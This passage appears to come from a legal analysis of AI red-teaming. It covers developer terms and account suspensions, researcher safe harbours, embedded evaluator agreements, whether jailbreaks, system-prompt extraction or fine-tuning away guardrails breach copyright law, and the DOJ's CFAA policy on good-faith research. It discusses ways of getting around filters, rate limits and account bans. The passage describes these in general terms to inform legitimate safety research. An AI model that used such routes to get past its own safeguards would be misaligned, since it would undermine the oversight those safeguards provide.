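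Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in March 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. For each company's main model, they recorded what access outsiders could get, whether there was a bug bounty or a safe harbour (a promise to shield researchers who meet stated conditions), and whether the company explained its suspensions and heard appeals. They added observations from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues. As they acknowledge, this sample was skewed because it left out anyone the rules had already deterred.

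Four of the seven show the range. The detail about Cohere comes from a summary the Knight First Amendment Institute published alongside the paper.

| Developer | Bypassing guardrails | Legal protection for researchers | Appeals against suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Terms forbade it | Security research, plus "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | Yes |
| Anthropic | Terms forbade it | Security research only, with Anthropic as sole judge of good faith | None found |
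| Google | Terms forbade it | Security research only | None found |
| Cohere | Allowed "adversarial attacks" if the tester followed disclosure rules | No explicit promise | None found |

The protection for security research covered only conventional problems, such as unauthorised access to accounts, but most jailbreak research is about what the model will say. A researcher who found a way into other customers' accounts might therefore have been better protected than one who got the model to write hate speech.

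Companies did enforce their terms. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest research, most often by Midjourney. An artist who reported that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem" lost access repeatedly. Midjourney gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked the artist's credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account.

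Researchers adapted in ways that made their work less useful. Some chose milder attacks, or studied text when images were the greater worry. Some had little explicit guidance on publication, so they showed their findings only to people they knew well. Many worked on Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test without risking the loss of an account.

The researcher who downloads a model has no terms of service to follow, but is still subject to the model's licence. Meta reserved the right to revoke access even to its downloadable models, and the Llama 2 licence cut off users who relied on the model's outputs in intellectual property litigation.

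These rules date from early 2024, and companies often rewrite their terms. The version in force on the day of the test is the one that counts, so a careful tester keeps a dated copy.

### What a breach can cost

Companies usually close the account rather than sue, since they can do so without going to court or showing a loss. A researcher who depends on the same account for other projects loses access for those too.

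A lawsuit is harder to win than the terms suggest. Damages for breach of contract are meant to put the company where it would have been if the customer had kept her promise. If the chatbot researcher had kept hers, the company would have avoided only some unusual conversations, which she probably paid for, so it may have little loss to recover.

In the earlier example, the company could try to claim the $3,000 its engineers spent reading her logs. Contract law has no equivalent of the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, so a sum too small for that Act may still support a claim. But the company would have to show that the expense was a foreseeable result of her breach. That may be difficult if its engineers routinely read logs anyway.

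Publication can cause much larger losses, for example if customers leave after reading about the jailbreak. The company would have to prove with reasonable certainty how many left and why, and explain why the tester's breach was to blame. The flaw existed before the tester found it, and customers who leave because a product is unsafe are reacting to the product. A court might well decide that the company must bear this loss itself.

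In the United States each side in a lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, but a contract can require the user to pay the company's. Midjourney's terms of December 2023, quoted by Longpre and colleagues, warned that if a user's knowing infringement of intellectual property cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You", and that it might also seek its legal fees. Such a clause could easily be used against a researcher who deliberately generates copies of famous images to show that the model can produce them.

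Even a weak claim can stop a project, because a company can send a threatening letter at little cost, while a graduate student may need a lawyer to answer it. The letter may also weaken the student's position under the CFAA, since the Ninth Circuit has treated a cease-and-desist letter as withdrawing permission to access a site. Courts have largely not tested how much a company could recover in contract damages for a jailbreak. OpenEvidence included a contract claim in its suit against Pathway, but withdrew the case before a judge could decide what the claim was worth.

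### Promises not to sue

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA and waive any terms that prohibited it. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, and would reinstate any it had suspended by mistake. They thought the most important condition was that the company not be the only judge of a researcher's good faith.

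The proposal protects only people who can show afterwards that they obeyed the law and followed the rules, so criminals could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers. But this does not help a company's automated filters, which have to determine immediately whether to block an account. The paper concedes that this is difficult and offers two solutions. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers in advance, give them access and answer for any misuse. Or companies could keep control of access but commit to an independent appeals process.

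OpenAI widened its safe harbour to cover "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, though the paper still found the scope somewhat ambiguous. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, recommended standard reports for AI flaws, disclosure programmes that cover much more than security, and a system for passing reports to everyone a flaw may affect. Such a system matters because one jailbreak may work on several companies' models. A researcher who wants to check that needs permission from each company.

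The security company HackerOne has since turned the idea of a legal safe harbour into a standard text. According to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026), an organisation that adopts it agrees to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised,
- refrain from legal action over it,
- grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and
- support the researcher if someone else pursues a claim over authorised research.

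In return, researchers must act in good faith, and the framework is meant to encourage them to disclose flaws responsibly. It supplements the safe harbour that HackerOne introduced in 2022 for conventional security research. The commitments SiliconANGLE lists do not include restoring suspended accounts, so they are closer to the legal half of the 2024 proposal than to the technical half. Any HackerOne customer can adopt the framework, but the launch report named no company that had. Researchers therefore have to check the policy of each company they want to test.

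An adopting company can make promises only for itself and cannot bind prosecutors, but its written authorisation would be a serious obstacle to charging someone with unauthorised access under the CFAA. It would help much less against a charge that doesn't depend on the owner's permission. Longpre and colleagues point out that knowingly generating certain kinds of content can be illegal even in a test.

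The company also cannot prevent a third party from suing the researcher. It can tell the court that it authorised the research, but this may not defeat a claim by someone whose private messages the researcher has read.

### Who can consent to what

HackerOne's framework covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. Often no single organisation controls an entire AI product. For example, a hospital might build a chatbot for its patients on another company's model and run it on a cloud provider's servers.

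- The model's developer can permit people to jailbreak its model. It cannot give them access to the hospital's patient records.
- The hospital can permit tests of its own chatbot. But it is also the developer's customer, and if the developer's terms forbid jailbreaks, inviting a tester to try them may put the hospital itself in breach.
- The cloud provider can set rules for its own machines. A test that overloads a server might affect other customers, and neither the hospital nor the developer can consent for them.
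- A patient can agree to let a tester see her own data. She cannot agree on behalf of other patients, or overrule the hospital about who may use its systems.

A tester could get permission from all of them, but it is usually easier to design a test that requires fewer permissions. If the hospital sets up a separate copy of the chatbot with invented patients, the tester doesn't need consent from real ones.

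How much a company can permit differs across the five cases. In the chatbot case, one company can permit nearly everything the researcher wants to do. In the web page case, the agent's developer cannot consent for the person whose mailbox the agent opens, even if it welcomes the test, so the tester would do better to recruit volunteers or use his own agents. A car manufacturer can invite people to try to fool its cars, but it has no authority over the traffic signs or the other drivers. A company that tests its own agent can authorise it to attack the company's equipment but not a stranger's. If the company wrongly believed that the stranger's computer was its own, this may help to show that it lacked criminal intent, but it does not mean that the owner consented.

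### The evaluator agreements of 2026

Outside evaluators have the clearest permission, but they have usually had to accept limits on what they can publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in November 2025 required evaluators to get the company's written approval before publishing. They also treated the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement as confidential. One excerpt, however, let researchers doing noncommercial work publish results from a publicly released version without approval. It also ended most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets.

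Such terms were still in use in mid-2026. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge. But in October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that during negotiations both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

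Two days later came Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The terms of three of the arrangements compare as follows:

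| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Within an agreed scope, across training, evaluations and internal use | A handful of models and selected evaluations |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
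| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Public reports, including on the limits of the work | Transluce controls the text, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

The details on METR come partly from Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic does not give the same freedom to everyone it works with. It approves its newer evaluators' reports, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026).

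A company's right to redact can remove the evidence a reader needs to judge a conclusion. The evaluators have therefore negotiated permission to describe the restrictions they worked under. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can also say whether redactions made a meaningful difference.

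The ban on discussing internal-only models is more serious. If Transluce finds a dangerous tendency in a model that OpenAI uses but has not released, it cannot publish the result. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear its complaints about access. OpenAI then decides whether the public learns of the problem.

An embedded evaluator also faces different legal risks from the chatbot researcher. She need not worry about jailbreaking a model the company asked her to test. But an agreed scope of access closes off some areas in the sense of *Van Buren*, so opening a folder outside that scope would expose her to a far stronger CFAA claim than any jailbreak would. Breaching confidentiality could also cost her much more than breaching ordinary terms of service, because unreleased models and trade secrets have commercial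 value that a company can try to prove.

### Are chosen evaluators independent?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. He thinks an accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

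METR has only the access that Anthropic has agreed to give it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The most important difference here is that bank supervisors have legal powers, and a bank cannot send them away when it dislikes their findings.

Another concern is that some companies pay their own evaluators. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and admitted when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors regardless of their findings, and some decline. Transluce is accepting only the computing, equipment and workspace it needs for its pilot. But OpenAI approves the individual staff members who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

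Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused mainly on access. Many safety researchers think it falls well short of what Altman promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that OpenAI has not kept the pledge, but welcomes the pilot because the evaluators are credible and OpenAI admitted them voluntarily.

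The best reply to the charge of dependence is an evaluator's published work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the review. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, and it described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

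This is good evidence that a chosen evaluator can contradict the company that let it in, but weaker evidence that it would do so if the stakes were higher and the company could end the arrangement. Outsiders who choose their own questions face less of that pressure, but they cannot see unreleased models or internal records. Transluce accepts that embedded assessments cannot replace other forms of public oversight, and says it will keep supporting wider access for other researchers. For now, the agreements authorise only the people they name, and the chatbot researcher still has to rely on her account and its terms.

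## Does copy-protection law forbid bypassing a model's guardrails?

A company that cannot prove hacking, and has lost too little to bother suing for breach of contract, might still try copyright law. Section 1201 forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and some researchers feared that guardrails counted as such locks. They asked the government for an exemption, but it refused in October 2024, mainly because it thought they did not need one.

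### Breaking locks and supplying the tools

Congress passed section 1201 in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Digital technology had made it easy to spread near-perfect copies of films and music, and Congress wanted to give legal backing to the locks that copyright owners were putting on their works.

The law makes it illegal to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to" a copyrighted work. It defines circumvention as descrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. It says a measure effectively controls access if a person ordinarily has to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to get to the work. A password is the standard example.

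Software testers risk violating section 1201 because computer programs are copyrighted works too, and manufacturers lock the programs inside cars, phones and medical devices. A tester who breaks the encryption on a device she owns may violate the law even if she never makes an illegal copy. *The 2027 DMCA Section 1201 Rulemaking Is Underway* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that the prohibition can apply even when the person's final use of the work is lawful. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether a violation requires some connection to copyright infringement. The Federal Circuit has required one, while the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has not.

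The penalties also explain the worry. A company that sues under section 1201 can choose damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving a loss. If a court treated each of 1,000 jailbreak prompts as a separate act, the researcher would owe at least $200,000, although the court could reduce this if she had no reason to think she was breaking the law. Violations are crimes only if they are wilful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain, which excludes most academics.

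Separate provisions forbid supplying technology, products or services that are designed mainly for circumvention, are marketed for that purpose, or have little other commercial use. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt certain uses from the ban on circumvention, but the statute does not let the Librarian lift the ban on supplying tools. A researcher with an exemption may therefore break a lock herself but still take a legal risk if she publishes the program she used.

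### The petition for AI research

People who want an exemption must show that the ban on circumvention is hindering lawful uses of a type of work, or is likely to within the next three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, gathers evidence and makes a recommendation to the Librarian. She must also consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department.

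*Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office's recommendation, describes a petition by Jonathan Weiss to let people bypass access controls on generative AI models in order to study bias and share their techniques. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and OpenPolicy asked for a broader exemption covering research on AI "trustworthiness", including discrimination, copyright infringement, sexual imagery and other harmful outputs that are not security flaws in the usual sense. A group of academics supported them. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner each sent a letter stressing the value of research into whether AI systems are safe and trustworthy.

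The opponents were an app industry association, the bodies behind the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition called Joint Creators. They argued first that an exemption for AI systems would be too broad, because manufacturers were building AI into televisions and disc players, and people might use the exemption to break the locks on films. At a hearing held by video on April 17, 2024, a representative of Joint Creators said the exemption could reach "any computer under the sun". The opponents also argued that the researchers had not identified any lock they needed to break, and that the research was stopped instead by the companies' terms of service, which the Copyright Office has no power to waive.

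The researchers' side replied that accounts, limits on the number of requests and guardrails were all technical barriers. But when opponents suggested that people might crack passwords, a speaker for the Hacking Policy Council dismissed the idea as a "hyperbolic diversion". That answer was reassuring about the researchers' intentions but weakened their legal case, because cracking a password is one of the few things they might have done that clearly counts as circumvention.

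The Register narrowed the request to services that companies host online, since nearly all the evidence was about those. She agreed that the research was valuable and thought any copying it involved was probably fair use, which copyright law permits. She still recommended refusing the request, because she didn't think section 1201 was what hindered the researchers.

Two of the researchers' own examples counted against them. A study of jailbreaks had left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because its owner, Baidu, suspended accounts after repeated attempts. The artist who kept losing access to Midjourney finished his project using new accounts. Both problems arose from the companies' control over accounts, and nobody had threatened a claim under section 1201. An exemption would not have stopped either company from closing an account.

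NTIA disagreed and supported an exemption. It argued that a researcher may reasonably fear section 1201 more than the terms of service, because its penalties can be heavier. That is a fair point, but the Register wanted at least one example of a project dropped because of section 1201, and the researchers had not supplied one. She also worried that an exemption might do harm by implying that everyone outside its terms was breaking the law. On October 28, 2024, the Librarian adopted rules based on her recommendations in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024).

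### Why a jailbreak is probably not circumvention

The researchers still got much of what they wanted from the refusal, because the Register explained why their methods were probably already legal under section 1201.

The Register first explained that a login is an access control, so hacking through one could violate section 1201. But most federal trial courts that have considered the question have held that entering a valid password is not circumvention, even if the person has no right to use it. Under that reading, a researcher who opens a new account after a ban, or borrows a colleague's, does not violate section 1201. The Register added that she was not approving of this conduct, which can still breach a contract. Copyright law is more lenient here than the CFAA, which does cover the use of stolen credentials.

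The Register next considered rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time but do not require her to provide information before she gets access. A researcher who programs her software to wait between requests is obeying the limit, and OpenAI's documentation explained how to do this. The Register was less sure about researchers who send requests from changing internet addresses, because there was little evidence. She relied on a case in which a website had blocked traffic from certain providers but remained open through others, and the court found that the block did not effectively control access.

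The Register reasoned that guardrails do not control access to a work, because a customer needs no special information or process to use the model and a "near infinite variety of prompts" will get an answer. The Register also considered guardrails unreliable in ordinary use, citing a study in which OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content although nobody was trying to evade them.

The appeals court decision in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004) supports this part. Lexmark, a printer company, argued that a chip check controlled access to the program running its printers, but anyone who bought a printer could read the program directly. The court compared this to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front.

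The second part of the argument is that a jailbreak does not circumvent the guardrail even if the guardrail counts as an access control. The system handles a jailbreak prompt like any other, and nothing in the evidence showed that such prompts disable or impair the filter. This part is less convincing because the statute also covers avoiding a measure, and most people would say that someone who rewords a question to get it past a filter has avoided the filter. The Register accepted that jailbreaks may avoid the "intent" of a safeguard.

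The first part is strong enough without the second, particularly because it is hard to say which copyrighted work a jailbreak gives access to. The customer never receives the model itself. The answer she gets is new text, and American copyright law generally does not protect text that a machine generated without a human author.

An AI company's best precedent is probably *MDY v. Blizzard*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2010. Blizzard used a program called Warden to detect players running software that played its online game World of Warcraft automatically, and to keep them out. MDY sold such software, which evaded Warden. The court held that Warden controlled access to the sights and sounds of the live game, and that MDY had violated the ban on supplying circumvention tools. A company could say that its filter likewise polices how customers use a live service. But Warden shut cheaters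 out of a copyrighted game, whereas a guardrail normally refuses one request and lets the customer type another. The comparison would be closer for a system that automatically locks out any user it detects attempting a jailbreak.

NTIA agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but disagreed with her about some jailbreaks. It thought a prompt that makes a model reveal its system prompt does circumvent an access control, because the developer trained the model to keep that text secret. This example is the hardest for the Register's position because people often write system prompts themselves, and a long one may well be original enough for copyright. The chatbot researcher is therefore safer asking for forbidden answers than for the company's hidden instructions. OpenEvidence made this kind of circumvention claim against Pathway in a lawsuit it later withdrew.

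### What the Register's view is worth in court

The Register's recommendation does not bind judges. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have had to decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

A judge would have good reasons to take this view seriously. The Copyright Office has studied section 1201 for more than two decades, its reading of the law on passwords follows a line of court decisions, and NTIA agreed with much of its analysis while opposing the result. But the Register limited her conclusions to the conduct "described in the record", and she called that record thin in several places. No AI company had to prove how its guardrails worked, and a company that sued could have engineers testify that its filter closes off part of the system.

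An exemption would have been a defence against any claim that the researcher had circumvented an access control. With only the recommendation, she has to persuade the judge that the Register was right. If she fails, the recommendation may help show that she had no reason to think she was breaking the law, which could reduce the damages.

### What remains exposed

Testers face a much greater risk when they break encryption, which the statute expressly mentions. Suppose a researcher buys a home security camera and decrypts its face recognition program to study it. Because the program is a copyrighted work protected by encryption, she needs an exemption.

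The existing exemption for good-faith security research may protect her. It applies to people who test a device they have lawfully acquired, or a system whose owner or operator has given permission, in order to find or fix a "security flaw or vulnerability". If she wants to know whether a burglar could take control of the camera, she is doing what the exemption is for. Her position is less clear if she is testing whether it misidentifies people with dark skin more often than others, because bias and inaccuracy can be serious faults without giving an attacker any way in.

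NTIA proposed that the Register read the exemption broadly, so that a tendency to produce biased or discriminatory output could count as a security flaw. The Register declined, noting that nobody had asked to expand that exemption and that she was not sure the evidence would have justified it. She added that the broader reading would do little for people testing hosted services without permission, since the exemption requires either permission or a lawfully acquired device. But she did not rule that bias research falls outside the exemption, so the researcher with the camera could still make NTIA's argument. The researcher could also avoid the problem by showing the camera photographs and recording its mistakes, because that doesn't involve breaking a lock.

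Publishing a method can be riskier than using it. If a jailbreak is not circumvention, a list of jailbreak prompts is not a circumvention tool, but a program that decrypts the camera's software is much more likely to be one, even if its author wrote it under the exemption. Weiss hoped the 2024 petition would let researchers share techniques, but it could not have covered all of them, because some are software for breaking real digital locks.

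### The downloaded model case

A researcher who downloads a model and removes its guardrails has an even better defence than the chatbot researcher. He already has the whole model, so, as with Lexmark's printer program, no technical barrier blocks his access to the work.

The Register did not decide his case, because she had limited her analysis to hosted services. She noted that researchers had not identified any work on open models that section 1201 had impeded. But she did consider removing guardrails by fine-tuning, and thought a claim based on it would face "several challenges". Safety training does not control access to a model. People who fine-tune a model for a harmless purpose can also weaken its safety training by accident, which would be unusual for an access control.

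It is also uncertain whether copyright protects model weights. The U.S. Copyright Office observed that nobody had conclusively settled this for generative models. Training produces the weights automatically, so it is debatable whether they have a human author. If copyright does not protect the weights, neither does section 1201, though it may still protect the ordinary software that comes with them.

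A licence that lets anyone modify the model for any purpose also helps him, because circumvention means acting "without the authority of the copyright owner" and the licence gives him that authority. A more restrictive licence might let him modify the model but forbid him to remove its safety features. If he removes them anyway, he still hasn't bypassed an access control, but he may have broken the licence. The developer could then sue for breach of contract, and also for copyright infringement if copyright protects the weights and the court treats the restriction as a condition of his right to copy or modify them. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the court distinguished such conditions from ordinary promises, whose breach supports only a contract claim.

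His position changes if the developer distributes encrypted weights and he obtains the key by defeating the software that guards it, or if he extracts a model from a phone app designed to keep it locked. Either act would be close to what Congress meant to prohibit in 1998, provided that the locked material is copyrighted. Once he has a lawful, unlocked copy, section 1201 does little to restrict what he trains it to do.

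### The 2027 rulemaking

The Register invited researchers to return with better evidence and said Congress might wish to act. The next proceeding, held every three years, is under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the petition period closed on August 24, 2026, and the Office published a proposed rule on October 28 that sorts the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters must submit evidence by December 7, 2026, opponents must respond by February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

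The Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which must go through the full process because opponents raised substantial objections. Gayed (2026) confirms in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, an investment newsletter article, that the security research exemption is among those she plans to recommend renewing. The exemption would keep its current form, so the doubt about bias and accuracy research would remain.

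It is less certain whether anyone has renewed the request for an AI research exemption. Gayed mentions classes on captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair, none of which concerns testing AI models, but his list is incomplete. He also reports that the Office confirmed that an existing exemption for academic text and data mining lets researchers break locks on works to compile training data. That helps people who build models at nonprofit institutions, but it does not cover bypassing the guardrails of a finished model. If none of the ten classes covers AI testing, researchers will have to wait for the following cycle, whose exemptions would not take effect until 2030, unless Congress acts first.

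## Does a good motive protect the tester?

A good motive makes little difference to whether researchers who test AI systems have broken the law. Because of a policy the Justice Department adopted in 2022, it matters much more when a federal prosecutor decides whether to charge them.

### Motive and intent

Intent is what a person means to do, and motive is why she wants to do it. Under section 1030(a)(2) of the CFAA, a prosecutor has to show that the defendant meant to get into a computer, or part of one, that was closed to her. A tester who deliberately opens a hospital's patient records to prove that strangers can read them has that intent, just as a thief would. Her motive is to protect the patients, but the Act does not make that a defence.

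In *Van Buren*, the sergeant's corrupt motive was irrelevant because he was allowed to open the records. By the same reasoning, a good motive should not protect a tester who opens records without permission.

Robert Morris, who wrote the runaway program of 1988, wanted to show that network security was poor. An appeals court still upheld his conviction in 1991, because the law required only that he intended to enter computers without authorisation, not that he intended to damage them. Congress has since rewritten the damage offences, but *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) still treats the case as a guide to how courts might handle AI agents.

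An honest mistake about the facts is different from a good motive. A tester who wrongly believes that the hospital has agreed to the test may lack the intent to enter without authorisation, but a tester who knows that it refused has that intent even if she thinks the public interest justifies going ahead.

Motive matters more when a purpose is part of the offence. Section 1030(a)(4) requires an intent to defraud, and (a)(7) an intent to extort. Seeking private financial gain can turn an (a)(2) misdemeanour into a felony. Judges can also consider motive at sentencing, but only after the researcher has been convicted.

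### The 2022 charging policy

The Justice Department's charging policy on the CFAA sets out when federal prosecutors should bring a case. It is in *9-48.000*, a section of the Department's manual for prosecutors. The Department announced it on May 19, 2022. According to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, the policy made official a position the Department had long held informally.

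Researchers had some reason to want written protection for good-faith testing. *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (Ahn and Contarino, 2022) mentions a case from 2000 in which the Department of Justice charged someone who had found a flaw in an email system and reported it to the provider. The Department dropped the charges only after the defendant appealed.

Under the policy, a prosecutor "should decline prosecution" if the evidence shows that the defendant was doing good-faith security research and intended to do so. The definition comes from a 2021 recommendation by the Register of Copyrights, and has three parts:

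- The researcher accesses a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability in good faith.
- She carries out the work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- She uses what she learns primarily to make that type of device, machine or online service, or the people who use it, safer or more secure.

The policy is valuable because the owner's permission is not on the list. A researcher who has permission is unlikely to need the policy.

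Ahn and Contarino warn that the word "solely" seems to leave prosecutors free to charge people who have mixed motives. Most researchers do, because they also want to publish a paper, earn a bounty or attract clients. The third part of the definition uses the word "primarily" instead, so one could argue that a researcher may profit from her findings as long as she entered the computer just to look for flaws. This reading is sensible, but the policy does not state it. A company that probes a rival's chatbot would find it harder to meet the definition.

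The policy expressly excludes people who look for security holes to extort money from the owners. The Department does not consider their work good faith, even if they call it research.

The rule on terms of service is separate and firmer. Prosecutors may not charge someone with exceeding authorised access merely because she broke the terms of a web service that anyone can join, or argue that the breach automatically ended her permission to use it. One of the policy's examples is creating fictional accounts on hiring websites, which is close to what the researchers in *Sandvig* planned to do. This rule protects the chatbot researcher whatever her motive, so it would also protect someone who jailbroke the model out of spite.

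The protection weakens if the company sends her a clear cease-and-desist letter. Once she has received and understood it, the Department will treat her as unauthorised, although a prosecutor should still decline the case if her work meets the definition of good-faith research. The policy is not entirely consistent about contracts. Its main text requires code or configuration, rather than a contract, to divide the computer into permitted and forbidden areas, but its commentary keeps a "narrow exception" for contracts that completely prohibit access to particular files or accounts.

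Before charging anyone under the CFAA, a federal prosecutor must consult the Justice Department's computer crime section in Washington. If the section advises against a charge of exceeding authorised access, the prosecutor needs approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to bring it.

The policy is still in effect in late 2026. The manual's text dates from May 2022, and *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) cited it on October 2, 2026 as the Department's current position.

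### What the policy does not cover

The policy is guidance for government lawyers and gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. If a prosecutor ignored it, the researcher could complain to the prosecutor's superiors but could not get the case dismissed on that ground. A later administration could withdraw the policy without asking Congress.

The federal promise not to prosecute research does not bind private companies or state prosecutors, who have their own computer crime laws. Ahn and Contarino think it may make lawsuits more likely, because promising not to prosecute research suggests that the research breaks the law. Judges decide for themselves what the CFAA means, so this inference shouldn't count for much in court, but it could still make a letter threatening a lawsuit more frightening.

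The policy also applies only to charges under the CFAA. It has no effect on the fraud laws that worry Xiao and colleagues.

The phrase "security flaw or vulnerability" is perhaps the most awkward limit for AI researchers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that testing AI for faults such as inaccuracy or toxicity is not necessarily security research. A jailbreak fits the definition fairly well because it defeats a control that the developer installed, but a test of whether a hiring model ranks women below equally qualified men fits badly. It is also unclear whether the copyright exemption for security research covers such tests.

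HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, agrees in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". This gap is less serious for someone who tests a public chatbot for bias through her own account, because she has probably not accessed anything without authorisation and so doesn't need an exception. It matters more to someone who has to get past a login to examine how a company's model treats people.

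### The guidance promised in 2024

The Department of Justice once planned to deal with some of this. Nicole Argentieri, then head of its Criminal Division, announced the plan in a speech, *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*. The Department's *Readout of the Criminal Division’s Symposium on Artificial Intelligence* dates the speech to October 2, 2024.

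The computer crime section would revise the Department of Justice's *A Framework for a Vulnerability Disclosure Program for Online Systems* (2017), which advises organisations on how to invite and handle reports of flaws. The new version would cover flaws in AI systems and problems under intellectual property law. The Department would also ask researchers and companies whether they worried that criminal statutes might apply to good-faith AI red teaming.

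Argentieri was friendly to research outside conventional security. She said red teaming could help protect people from discrimination, and that good-faith research in the public interest deserved encouragement. She also supported clarifying the copyright exemption to cover research into bias and other harmful outputs. But a revised framework would have been advice to organisations, and she did not promise to change the charging policy.

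The revision does not seem to have appeared. CyberScoop reported in early 2026 that HackerOne had pressed the Department to explain how the charging policy applied to AI. HackerOne launched its own safe harbour for companies to adopt because no further guidance had come. The administration changed in January 2025, and the speech is now on the Department's archive site with a warning that it may be outdated. The archiving is weak evidence by itself, because the Department has also archived its 2022 announcement of the charging policy, and that policy is still in force.

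### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mostly concerns government cybersecurity and early official access to powerful models. Section 4 gives priority to CFAA cases involving AI. It applies to anyone who uses AI to "illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", or who uses AI during such illegal access to further another crime.

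Section 4 therefore matters only if the access or damage is already illegal. The chatbot researcher uses AI, but the order does not add to her legal risk unless her jailbreak is unauthorised access.

Section 4 does not mention research, testing or good faith. The word "researchers" appears twice elsewhere in the order, once in praise of the country's AI industry and once in a provision about sharing the results of government tests. The order therefore contains no exception for researchers, but it does not cancel the one in the charging policy, so a prosecutor can prioritize AI crimes and still decline a case of good-faith research.

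It may still influence close cases. Under the charging policy, prosecutors should already consider whether a case involves a new area of crime or a novel technique, because deterrence may then matter more. Someone who tests AI agents in an unfamiliar way could fit both descriptions. Section 4 also names the federal laws on wire fraud and identity documents, and the charging policy has no good-faith exception for those.

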